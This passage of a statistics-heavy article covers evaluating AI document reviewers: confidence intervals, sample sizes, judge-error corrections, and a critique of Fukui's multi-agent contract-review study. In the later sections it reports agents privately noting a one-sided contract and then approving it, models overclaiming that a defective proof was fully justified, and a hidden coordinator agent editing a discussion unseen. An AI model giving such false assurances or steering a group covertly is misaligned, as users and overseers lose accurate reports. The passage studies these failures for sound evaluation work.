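| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The last column comes from the Wilson interval, a common alternative. For *x* flags in *n* controls and a measured rate $\hat f = x/n$, its limits are

$$\frac{x + k^2/2}{n + k^2} \pm \frac{k\sqrt{n}}{n+k^2}\sqrt{\hat f(1-\hat f) + \frac{k^2}{4n}}, \qquad k = 1.96.$$

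The Wilson and exact intervals are both better than the textbook interval, which is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. (A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate varies from one test to another.) With no false positives, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the true rate were certain to be zero. With one false positive in 24, it runs from −3.8% to 12.2%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.7% to 20.2% and the exact one from 0.1% to 21.1%. The textbook interval can also be too narrow with larger samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which "95%" textbook intervals based on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

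Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it is usually wider than necessary. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval. Both have weaknesses near zero, where one hopes the false-positive rate will be. If the true rate is 0.7%, a test with 24 controls will produce at least one false positive about 16% of the time, and the Wilson interval will then lie entirely above the true rate. If there are no false positives in 24 controls, the Jeffreys interval has an upper limit of only 9.8%. Brown and colleagues consider such limits too low and replace them with the exact limit. The exact upper limit therefore seems safer for a claim that a reviewer raises few or no false alarms.

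### How many controls a comparison needs

Comparing two reviewers takes far more controls than finding that one of them is very bad. Suppose one reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound documents and another 10%, and each reads its own set of *n* controls. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a test to find a significant difference 80% of the time (80% *power*), the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

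$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,[f_1(1-f_1) + f_2(1-f_2)]}{(f_1-f_2)^2}.$$

For 5% and 10%, *n* is about 430 controls per reviewer.

| True false-positive rates | Controls needed per reviewer |
|---|---|
| 5% and 30% | about 33 |
| 5% and 20% | about 73 |
| 2% and 10% | about 135 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 |

The smallest numbers are rough because the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation. The 48 controls in the backtest benchmark were more than enough to distinguish GPT-4o mini, which flagged 79% of them, from DeepSeek, which flagged none. But if one reviewer's true false-positive rate is 5% and another's is 10%, a test with 48 controls for each would find a significant difference only about 15% of the time.

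### Two reviewers on the same controls

Testers comparing two reviewers can often use fewer controls if they give both reviewers the same ones. Some controls are harder than others, and a hard control tends to affect both reviewers, so it adds less noise to the comparison than it would if only one reviewer saw it. When two models answer the same questions, Miller (2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

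For yes-or-no results, the usual method is McNemar's test. It ignores controls that both reviewers flag or both pass, because these don't show which reviewer is worse. If the two have the same false-positive rate, each remaining control is equally likely to have its flag from either one, like a coin toss. With $n_A$ controls flagged only by reviewer A, $n_B$ flagged only by B, and *n* the sum of the two, the exact p-value is

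$$P = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(n_A,\,n_B)} \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

If A alone and B alone flag the same number of controls, the p-value is 1. Suppose instead that A alone flags seven controls and B alone flags one. The chance that eight fair coin tosses split at least this unevenly, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 8)/256, or 0.070, which is not significant at the 5% level. If every disagreement goes the same way, the result is significant only with six or more disagreements.

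Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, use the same counts, seven and one, from a study of children before and after a stem cell transplant. They argue that the exact test is too cautious. At the 5% level, it would have reported a false difference less than 3% of the time in 88% of the 9,595 situations they examined. They prefer the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 8/256, from the exact p-value, giving 0.039. Its rate of false differences never exceeded 5% in the situations they examined. Testers should choose the version before they see the results, because the two can disagree about significance, as they do here.

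Testing two reviewers on the same controls helps more when their false alarms overlap. If a reviewer with a 5% false-positive rate flags only controls that a reviewer with a 10% rate also flags, about 150 shared controls are enough to tell the two rates apart. If their false alarms are unrelated, the test still takes about 430 controls, although both reviewers can use the same ones.

### Checks that are not independent

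All these calculations assume that each result is independent of the others, which is often untrue in document review. A single misreading may produce several false flags in one report, and the reviewer may well make the same mistake when it reads the contract again. Contracts written from one template can also share the clause that the reviewer misreads.

The *design effect* measures how much information this costs. If the results come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between two results in the same group, it is

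$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m-1).$$

Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent results that would provide the same information. Suppose a reviewer reads controls in 24 runs, and the judge checks each report for four possible false claims, making 96 checks. If the correlation between checks in the same run is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 3, or 2.5, and the effective sample size is about 38. If the judge finds no false claims, the exact upper limit would be 3.8% for 96 independent checks but about 9% for 38.

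Repeated runs of the same documents can reduce the effective sample size even more. If the 24 runs cover only four documents, with six runs each, every document contributes 24 checks. With a correlation of 0.5 among the checks on each document, the design effect is 12.5 and the effective sample size is under 8. More runs would hardly help, because with four documents and this correlation the effective sample size can never exceed 4/0.5, or 8.

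A correlation of 0.5 would be high in some other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a typical range of 0 to 0.20, for instance among students in the same seminar group. But repeated runs of one model on one document vary less than different students do. In Mahmud's hardware test, GPT-5.4 often repeated a wrong verdict in all five runs. If no control has a false flag, the controls can't be used to estimate the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count documents rather than checks.

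Ignoring such groups can also make the standard error much too small in other language-model tests. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Grouping the questions by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large, a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, grouping raised the standard error by only 10%.

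Repeated runs still reduce the noise from a model's varying answers. In Miller's example, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

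### Resampling by document

Testers can avoid estimating the correlation by using a *bootstrap* that keeps each document's results together. Suppose a reviewer reads eight control contracts six times each. It flags one contract in all six runs, another in five and a third in one, and never flags the other five. That makes 12 flagged reviews out of 48, or 25%.

A computer draws eight contracts at random from these eight, allowing repeats, and takes all six runs of each contract it draws. One draw might include the worst contract twice and another might leave it out. The computer calculates the false-positive rate for each of 10,000 draws, and the middle 95% of the results range from roughly 2% to 54%. Treating the 48 reviews as independent gives a Wilson interval of 15% to 39%, which is much too narrow because most of the false positives come from two contracts.

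*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in this way, including repeated answers to one question and questions about a shared passage. But Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few questions. In their simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups performed well at every sample size. If no control has a false flag, every resample gives 0%, so the bootstrap range has zero width, like the textbook interval. An exact limit based on the number of separate documents then represents the uncertainty better.

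### A gain that looks free

Testers sometimes report that a new prompt significantly improved detection while the change in false positives was not significant. Readers may take this to mean that the new prompt did not increase false positives. In the following invented test, each prompt is tested on its own 200 contracts with one planted defect each and its own 40 controls.

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Change | 95% interval for the change |
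|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects detected (of 200) | 120 (60%) | 144 (72%) | +12 points | +3 to +21 points |
| Controls flagged (of 40) | 2 (5%) | 6 (15%) | +10 points | −4 to +25 points |

The rise in detection is significant because its interval lies entirely above zero. The rise in false positives is not significant, but the best estimate is that the rate tripled, and the data are compatible with a rise of 25 points. The two results differ in significance mainly because the test had five times as many defective contracts as controls. The raw rates suggest that discrimination, d', fell from 1.90 to 1.62. If d' had stayed at 1.90, the false-positive rate at the new detection rate would have been about 9%.

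To show that a gain is nearly free, testers have to decide beforehand how large a rise in false positives they would accept, and then show that the whole interval lies below that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its margins in advance in this way, for a test of changes in models' behaviour. The method needs many controls. If both prompts truly flag 5% of sound contracts, ruling out a rise of 5 points with 80% power takes about 300 controls per prompt, and ruling out a rise of 3 points takes about 830. (Giving both prompts the same controls would reduce these numbers.)

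Separate intervals for the changes in detection and false positives also don't show how the two changes are related. Testers can examine them together with the same kind of bootstrap. Each time the computer draws a source document, it includes the defective version, the control, and every run under both prompts. It then calculates both changes from the full resample. Testers can plot the two changes against each other for 10,000 resamples. The share of points with higher detection and an acceptable change in false positives is a rough measure of how well the test supports a gain in detection without too many more false positives. In the invented test, the prompts have separate documents, so the computer would resample each set separately. Only about 9% of the resamples would show better detection with a rise in false positives of no more than 2 points.

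### The standard error of d'

A value of d' inherits the uncertainty of both rates. With $n_d$ defective documents and $n_c$ controls, all independent, its standard error is approximately

$$SE(d') \approx \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n_d\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_c\,\varphi(z(F))^2}},$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The curve is very low in its tails, so when *F* is close to zero, a small change in *F* produces a large change in z(*F*) and therefore in d'. The table assumes a detection rate of 90% and 48 documents of each kind.

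| False-positive rate | d' | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.81 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 2.56 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 0.39 |
| 2% | 3.34 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 3.61 | 0.59 |

The last row is optimistic, because a 1% rate means an average of about half a false positive in 48 controls, and the approximation is unreliable at such low counts. The log-linear correction keeps d' finite when the count is zero, but it adds no information about the true rate.

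In the invented prompt test, the standard error of d' is 0.35 for the old prompt and 0.26 for the new one. The difference in d' between the prompts, −0.28, has a standard error of 0.43, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Its 95% interval runs from about −1.1 to +0.6, so the test can't show whether discrimination improved or worsened. About 93% of the variance in the old prompt's d' comes from the 40 controls, so adding more defective contracts would barely reduce that variance.

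*The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* gives an example with 14 signal trials and 14 noise trials. Ten hits and four false alarms produce a d' of 1.13 with a standard error of 0.50, so the true value could plausibly range from about 0.15 to 2.1.

Regression can estimate d' and *c* together without any correction for zero counts. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* did this for family doctors who decided which of 48 described patients to refer urgently. The model also accounted for each doctor making many decisions, and it could do the same for repeated runs of a document. But an estimate with a small standard error can still be wrong if the assumption about spread is wrong. In simulations in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, $d_a$ was the only measure that kept false reports of a difference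 near 5% whether or not the two groups varied equally.

### Choosing a prompt on the reported controls

Testers who try several prompts and report the one with the fewest false positives will usually report a rate that is too low. Suppose ten prompts each have a true false-positive rate of 10%, and their errors on 48 controls are independent. There is a 75% chance that at least one prompt flags two or fewer controls, which is a measured rate of about 4% or less. That prompt's expected rate on new controls is still 10%. The bias is smaller when the prompts tend to fail on the same controls, but it disappears only if they behave identically.

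The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of documents and test it on another, as Mahmud did when choosing a panel of three models. The two versions of a matched pair should stay in the same set, and so should all contracts from the same template. Otherwise the testers may adapt the prompt to a clause that appears again in the final test. *evalci* corrects its p-values for every comparison the testers ran, not just those they report. This reduces false claims of significance, but it does not correct the chosen prompt's measured rate.

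### Errors by the judge

The calculations so far also assume that the judge is always right. Suppose the judge has to decide whether each control review contains a false defect claim. Its *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of reviews with such a claim that it recognises, and its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of reviews without one that it passes. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the measured rate *m* combines correct recognitions with the judge's own false alarms:

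$$m = q_1 f + (1-q_0)(1-f).$$

Solving for *f* gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978 and was first used for medical screening:

$$f = \frac{m + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reports false claims in 6% of control reviews, the corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 1.2%. In 1,000 control reviews, about 12 would contain a false claim, and the judge would detect about 11 of them. It would also wrongly report false claims in about 49 of the other 988, so most of the measured false positives would be the judge's mistakes.

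*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. The judge in this example overestimates any true rate below 33%, and most reviewers worth using should fall in that range.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's errors. If the true specificity were 97%, the same 6% would imply a rate of 3.4%. If it were 93%, the formula would give a negative rate, which is impossible. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate an interval that includes uncertainty from both the human-checked reviews and the test. If people had estimated specificity from 100 reviews and sensitivity from 50, the interval for the corrected rate would run from 0% to about 6%, even with 1,000 control reviews in the main test. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 100 reviews used for specificity,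 so enlarging the main test would hardly narrow the interval.

### When the correction fails

The formula gave useless or misleading answers in several studies. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity from only three human labels on one set of films, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge reported no defects in one batch of conversations with AI agents, although people had confirmed 23, and the formula cannot recover missed defects when the judge reports none. The same study warns against combining a sensitivity measured for types of defect with a rate measured per turn of conversation. Similarly, in document review, a judge's error rate per flag would be the wrong number for correcting a rate per document.

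*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of the same paper made similar points. Its judge had a specificity of 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, and the study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%. That cutoff is uncertain, because three errors in 94 are compatible with an error rate from about 1% to 9%. The study's intervals allowed for this uncertainty by varying the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each bootstrap draw, along with resampling whole papers.

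Comparisons between reviewers are riskier still. Youden's *J*, the denominator of the formula ($q_0 + q_1 - 1$), is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when testers estimate a judge's errors once and use them for two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

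| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same judge errors for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate judge errors | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse and gave it an interval that excluded the true value. Separate corrections avoided that, but their interval was too wide to be useful. The problem was milder on mathematics questions, where the judge's *J* was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could have been due to chance. Even so, the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when it is low or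 differs between models. An AI reviewer that writes long, hedged reports could easily be harder to judge than one that lists its objections plainly, so testers shouldn't assume that the judge's error rates are the same for both.

*Prediction-powered inference* is an alternative that doesn't divide by *J*. In its simplest form, people check a random sample of the reviews, and the testers subtract the judge's average error in that sample from the measured rate. If the judge reports false claims in 12 of 200 checked control reviews and people find them in only 3, the judge overstates the rate by 4.5 points, so a measured 6% becomes 1.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. But Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when the checked sample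 differs from the test, so each reviewer needs its own sample of checked reviews. In Fiedler's biology case, a refined version of the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty that judging more documents with the same setup doesn't reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in two applications, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. With a few dozen controls, people can read every report and check each claim against the document. This takes less work than building a separate set of human-checked reviews to estimate the judge's errors.

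## A study in which detection and false alarms rose together

Fukui's study of documents divided among several copies of a model has few controls, several checks per report and a language model as judge. Newer Anthropic models missed fewer contradictions than older ones but raised more false alarms. Fukui argues that both changes come from a single shift towards flagging more readily. The evidence for this is weaker than for the study's other main finding, that dividing a document makes its contradictions very hard to find.

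### One agent or five

When several copies of a model, here called *agents*, divide a document among themselves, the user may never know. The agents can easily miss contradictions between distant sections, because the one that reads the Singapore arbitration clause may never see the clause about the Tokyo court.

Fukui had ten model configurations review the same four documents, with sixteen planted contradictions in all. Either a single agent read the whole document, or a group of five agents worked with separate parts. Each report had four checks, so each configuration's group reviews gave 160 checks on defective documents and 96 on controls.

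| Configuration | Contradictions found by one agent | Found by the group (of 160) | False positives by the group on controls (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 9 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 78% | 22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning on | 77% | 42 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 2 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 79% | 0 | 0 |
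| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the ten configurations found most of the contradictions when one agent had the whole document, but each found at least two-thirds fewer when agents worked in a group. The tenth, Llama, found hardly any either way. Extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers, helped Opus 4.7's group find 42 contradictions instead of 22, still only about a third of what a single agent found.

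Fukui's main runs assigned sections to agents differently from the publicly registered plan. Fukui therefore ran a smaller test with the corrected assignment, using Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning and two of the four documents. Fukui interprets the result as confirming that dividing sections among agents itself causes the fall, but does not present it as a replication for all ten configurations.

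The published false-positive rates cover only groups, not single agents, so nobody can calculate how much of the fall is a loss of discrimination and how much is a greater reluctance to report contradictions. Most of it is probably lost discrimination. For a single Sonnet 4.5 agent to have a d' as low as its group's, it would have to report about 59% of the removed contradictions when it read the controls. That seems unlikely because the judge accepts a flag only if it identifies the specific conflict.

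### The claim about newer models

Fukui's claim about false alarms concerns the five Anthropic configurations. From the first configuration to the last, the share of contradictions that the group missed fell from 94.4% to 73.8%, while the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 9.4%. Fukui used signal detection theory to test whether the newer models had become better at recognising contradictions or only more inclined to report them. The standard errors in the table are calculated from the published counts, not reported by Fukui, and assume that every check is independent.

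| Configuration | Control reports with a false positive (of 24) | d' | Standard error of d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 4 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning on | 6 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.96 |

Discrimination ends about where it began, while the criterion falls by almost half. Fukui concludes that the fall in misses and the rise in false alarms are the same change, and links it to *alignment*, the training meant to make a model behave safely and helpfully. On this account, each newer configuration has had more of that training and so reports a defect on less evidence.

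The study calls this effect *iatrogenic*, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. The idea comes from Fukui's *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), which argues more broadly that safety training systematically produces disordered behaviour in groups of models. The document study uses the word more narrowly, for harm that grows with the treatment and is absent without it. Fukui does not claim to have identified which training step is responsible.

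Fukui offers two main tests. The first is for a steady rise in false positives across the five configurations, and it gives a p-value of 0.011 when counting reports and 0.0009 when counting checks. The second compares Anthropic's configurations, which produced 21 false positives in 480 checks, with the five models from other developers, which produced 3 in 480 (p = 0.00023).

Fukui acknowledges several limits. The judge is a language model, the cut at 8,000 characters may affect some developers' models more than others, and the claim about the criterion rests on only six models. Fukui also reports that the direct comparison between Sonnet 4.5 and the last configuration is significant by check (p = 0.018) but not by report (p = 0.097).

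### Nine checks or six reports

The 1.0% and 9.4% are 1 and 9 of 96 checks. Fukui defines the false-positive rate as a share of control runs but prints the share of checks. The false positives came from 1 and 6 of the 24 control reports, so the rates by report are 4% and 25%. A user of the last configuration would have seen a false report of a contradiction in a quarter of the control reports, rather than in 9.4% of them.

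Counting by check also overstates the evidence if false positives tend to cluster in the same reports. Here they seem to cluster only slightly. The last configuration's 9 false positives fell in 6 reports, compared with an average of about 8 expected if the checks were independent. The trend across all five configurations is significant even when counted by report, because it draws on 120 control reports, while the direct comparison uses only 48.

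The trend depends on how one treats the last configuration, which is Opus 4.7 again with a different setting. Leaving it out raises the by-report p-value from 0.011 to about 0.09. Keeping it but giving both Opus 4.7 configurations the same place in the order gives a p-value of about 0.018. False alarms probably increased over this series, at least on these documents.

It is much less certain whether they would increase on other documents. The 160 checks on defective documents repeat the same sixteen contradictions about ten times each. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on software designs, reports similar repetition explicitly, stating that the 423 chances to find a defect in one of its conditions were 141 planted defects, each reviewed three times. Counted the same way, Fukui's test has sixteen defects in four documents, and one document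 with a clause that is unusually easy to mistake for a defect could produce many of the false positives.

### Did discrimination stay the same?

The claim that only the criterion moved requires d' to have stayed roughly constant, which the study can't establish. The estimates of d' for the first and last configurations differ by 0.07. If all the checks are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.41, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to +0.9. A rise of 0.8 in d' would be enough to increase detection from 6% to about 22% with no increase in false alarms. The data therefore allow for most of the gain in detection to have come from better discrimination, but also for a substantial loss of discrimination.

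These estimates depend on very few false positives. Sonnet 4.5 had one. With none, its d' would have been 1.00 instead of 0.59, and with two it would have been 0.38. If the last configuration had raised 4 false positives instead of 9, its d' would have been 1.05, and it would have appeared to be a better reviewer with the same 42 detections. Whether d' rises or falls between configurations also depends on the log-linear correction. Without the correction, it falls slightly, from 0.72 to 0.68.

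Counting whole reports avoids treating the checks within a report as independent. Sonnet 4.5's group found at least one contradiction in 8 of 40 defective documents and raised at least one false alarm on 1 of 24 controls, for a corrected d' of 0.74. The last configuration found at least one contradiction in 24 of 40 and raised a false alarm on 6 of 24, for a d' of 0.89. The difference is 0.15, give or take about 1.1, and that margin doesn't account for the reports covering the same few documents.

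The fall in *c* is much larger than its margin of error, but only part of it reflects more false alarms. *c* also falls when a reviewer finds more defects and its false alarms stay the same. If the last configuration had kept its 42 detections but produced only one false positive, the same number as Sonnet 4.5, its *c* would have been 1.39, so the extra detections alone account for about half of the fall from 1.86 to 0.96. *c* also rises from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 before it drops, although Fukui describes the fall as steady.

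Fukui also counts the group reviews that missed all four contradictions, which fell from 32 to 16 of 40, and presents this count as an independent check. The count closely follows *c*, but their agreement adds little because both measures use the same detections. A group that finds more contradictions will tend to have both a lower *c* and fewer reviews that miss everything.

These calculations all assume equal spread. If the slope were 0.6, as in the earlier example, the same counts would imply a rise of about 0.5 in $d_a$, a measure that allows for unequal spread. Fukui's groups gave no confidence ratings that could show which assumption is right.

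### Groups that reported almost nothing

Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 found no contradictions in a group and raised no false alarms. They did not distinguish defective documents from controls, so their d' should be 0, but the study reports −0.17 for all three. The value is negative only because there were 160 checks on defective documents and 96 on controls. The log-linear correction turns 0 of 160 into 0.5/161, or 0.31%, and 0 of 96 into 0.5/97, or 0.52%, as if the models had flagged controls slightly more often than defective documents. With 160 checks of each kind, their d' would be 0.

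Fukui rightly doesn't interpret *c* for these models. But he interprets it for any model with d' above 0, and very few detections can decide whether a model meets that threshold. A single detection in 160 checks would have given any of the three a d' of 0.21 and moved it into the interpretable group. Gemini is in that group because of three detections. Of the six models in the group, only Opus 4.7 with reasoning on has a d' more than two standard errors above zero.

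The comparison between developers has a related weakness. Anthropic's configurations raised seven times as many false alarms as the others, and the difference remains when counted by report rather than by check (15 of 120 against at most 3 of 120, with a p-value of about 0.006 or less). But Anthropic's groups also found about 17 times as many contradictions, 86 against 5. The other developers' groups reported a contradiction in 5 of 800 checks on defective documents and 3 of 480 on controls, or 0.625% in both cases. As a set, they did not measurably distinguish defective documents from controls, so their low false-positive rate is no evidence that their training produced a better balance between detection and false alarms. A judge that wrongly answered "yes" in about 0.6% of checks would produce the same figures.

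The study includes only one model from each developer other than Anthropic, so the comparison also cannot show that the criterion stayed the same in their models, although Fukui says that it drifts almost nowhere outside Anthropic. Testing whether OpenAI's or Google's models came to flag more readily would require at least two generations of each.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which flags on the controls counted. The total of 96 comes from four checks on each of 24 reports, which suggests that the judge checked only for the four removed contradictions, as in keyed scoring. Fukui's written definition is broader and would count any report that asserts a defect. Fukui has released the judge's instructions and all the reports, so other researchers can check which rule applied and rescore the controls.

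Shah and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in one set of experiments by counting false alarms on correct answers in two ways. One score counts every objection, and the other counts only objections claiming that the cited rule does not apply. Readers can use the two scores to distinguish a reviewer that seldom raises that particular objection from one that seldom objects at all.

An earlier experiment used a detection rule that was too broad. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026), groups of Sonnet 4.5 agents reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. A program searched their discussions for keywords and credited at least one detection in all 125 runs. It also found keywords in all 60 runs with a clean specification. Matches averaged 25 per run for the clean version and 46 for the defective one. Most of the matches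 on clean specifications concerned privacy and surveillance, which the agents discussed whether or not the specification contained the planted privacy problem. Replacing the keywords with a judge and an answer key was a clear improvement.

### Noticed but not reported

Fukui also read the reports that missed all four contradictions, together with private notes that the agents wrote during the task. In a review by Grok-4's group, the agents spent their final turns discussing their own teamwork and whether an absent member called Emma would speak. A single Grok-4 agent had found two of the four contradictions in the same document. (Emma is probably the hidden coordinator. In the earlier experiment with software specifications, an agent of that name edited the discussion while the others did not know that a coordinator existed.)

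Fukui is more interested in a review by Opus 4.7's group. In private notes, one agent described the contract as "mutual on the surface" but one-sided underneath, and listed sections that all favoured the same party. The group approved the work in its final report, which mentioned none of the four contradictions. Fukui compares this to *anosodiaphoria*, a neurological condition in which patients know about an impairment but are indifferent to it. Fukui uses the comparison to describe the behaviour, and does not claim that the model has feelings or that its indifference has the same cause.

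But the notes don't show that the agent had noticed the contradictions. The planted defects were conflicts between clauses, and a contract can favour one party in every clause and still be consistent. In the passages Fukui quotes, the agent never says that two clauses cannot both hold. If it had put those remarks in the final report, the judge should still have scored four misses.

A real discovery could also get lost because the other agents never heard about it. In the earlier experiment, they could not see these private notes, so a finding reached the discussion only if the agent who made it repeated it there. The same could have happened in the document study if its notes were also private.

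*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes another way models can read a defect without reporting it. Models received a file containing a mathematical proof with one defective step. Some approved the proof after restating that step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change. They also stated that every step had a justification, but the defective step, unlike the others, had none. The study tentatively interprets this as the models recognising a familiar argument and reconstructing it instead of checking the written proof.

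Fukui tried to measure how often groups gave this kind of false assurance but could not do so reliably. The judge's precision was only 17% to 50% across three versions of its instructions, and a keyword search didn't separate false assurances from ordinary agreement. Fukui was therefore right not to report a rate, but without one the examples can't show whether newer models do this more often. Fukui also declined to use human coders because they might share the models' blind spots. That seems too cautious, since two lawyers could at least agree on whether a note names a particular contradiction.

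### What changes between model generations

Even if the criterion shifted and discrimination did not, release order is a poor measure of alignment training. Developers change many things between models, including the training data, model size, and how the model reasons or works with other agents. The series also alternates between two product lines, Sonnet and the larger Opus. Fukui has no separate measure of how much alignment training each model received.

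The clearest problem with crediting stronger alignment for the additional detections is the last step in the series, which turned on extended reasoning in Opus 4.7 without adding any alignment training. Contradictions found rose from 22 to 42, and false positives rose from 6 to 9. This step accounts for 20 of the 33 additional detections between the first and last configurations, and 3 of the 8 additional false positives.

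Fukui argues that growing ability can't explain the trend, because single agents from all five configurations found similar shares of the contradictions, between 66% and 79%. This is a reasonable point about reading a whole document, but in a group, one agent must also mention a clause that looks harmless, and another must connect it to a clause in its own part. Newer models could have become better at this without improving when they work alone.

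Fukui also describes fewer misses and more false alarms as inseparable, but that follows only if the reviewer's ability to tell defective work from sound work is fixed. In the backtest study, telling DeepSeek that sound examples are common removed all of its false positives on code without causing any misses.

### A design that would test the claim

A direct test would train several versions of one base model that differ only in how much alignment training they receive. Other versions should get the same amount of a different kind of extra training, such as training on longer reasoning, to check whether extra training of any kind makes a model more likely to flag problems. All versions would use the same reasoning setting and limit on report length. A developer could run this test with its own models, and other researchers could use an open-weight model.

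Changing the instructions in the prompt would be easier, but even a clear effect of the instructions would not establish what training does. In the experiment with software specifications, Fukui kept the model the same and gave some groups a long list of ethical principles and others none. Groups in both conditions found nearly every planted error, so the results could hardly have shown a difference in detection.

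Each version should review both defective documents and controls under three conditions: one agent with the whole document, a group in which every agent has the whole document, and a group in which each agent has only a part. The second condition would separate the effect of working in a group from the effect of dividing the text. *The More the Better?* (2026) uses the second arrangement to review credit memos.

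The test would need far more than four documents. *The More the Better?* uses 300 memos, each written by a program from a record in a public dataset so that another program can verify every defect. Its agents check six requirements per memo, and 1,136 of the 1,800 memo-requirement pairs are free of defects. But only 21 memos have no defect anywhere, so the set would give a much more precise false-positive rate per requirement than per document. To answer Fukui's question, testers should build a control with no defects at all for every defective document.

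To show that discrimination stayed constant, the testers would have to choose a margin in advance. Suppose they accept any change in d' smaller than 0.5. This margin is generous: at a 10% false-positive rate, it is the difference between detecting 60% and 77% of defects. If d' truly stays the same, and detection and false alarms are as rare as in Fukui's groups, a test with 80% power would need about 790 independent documents of each kind for each version. If the contradictions were easier, and each version found about 60% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the controls, about 380 would be enough. Using the same documents for every version would probably reduce both numbers.

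The scoring should count every contradiction claimed in a control, and separately count claims about the ones the testers removed. It should also measure the judge's own mistakes. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* does this with six *sham defects* per document, which exist only in the list given to the judge. If the judge says a review reported one of them, either the judge is wrong or the reviewer invented that defect, so a person should read those cases. The study also resamples whole documents and recalculates the judge's error rates each time, so the final comparison includes the uncertainty about the judge. Asking for a confidence rating with each flag would also let the testers check the assumption of equal spread.

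Fukui's interpretation would have good support if more alignment training increased both detections and false positives, and if the whole interval for the change in d' lay within the chosen margin. If more training on reasoning had the same effect, alignment would not be the specific cause.
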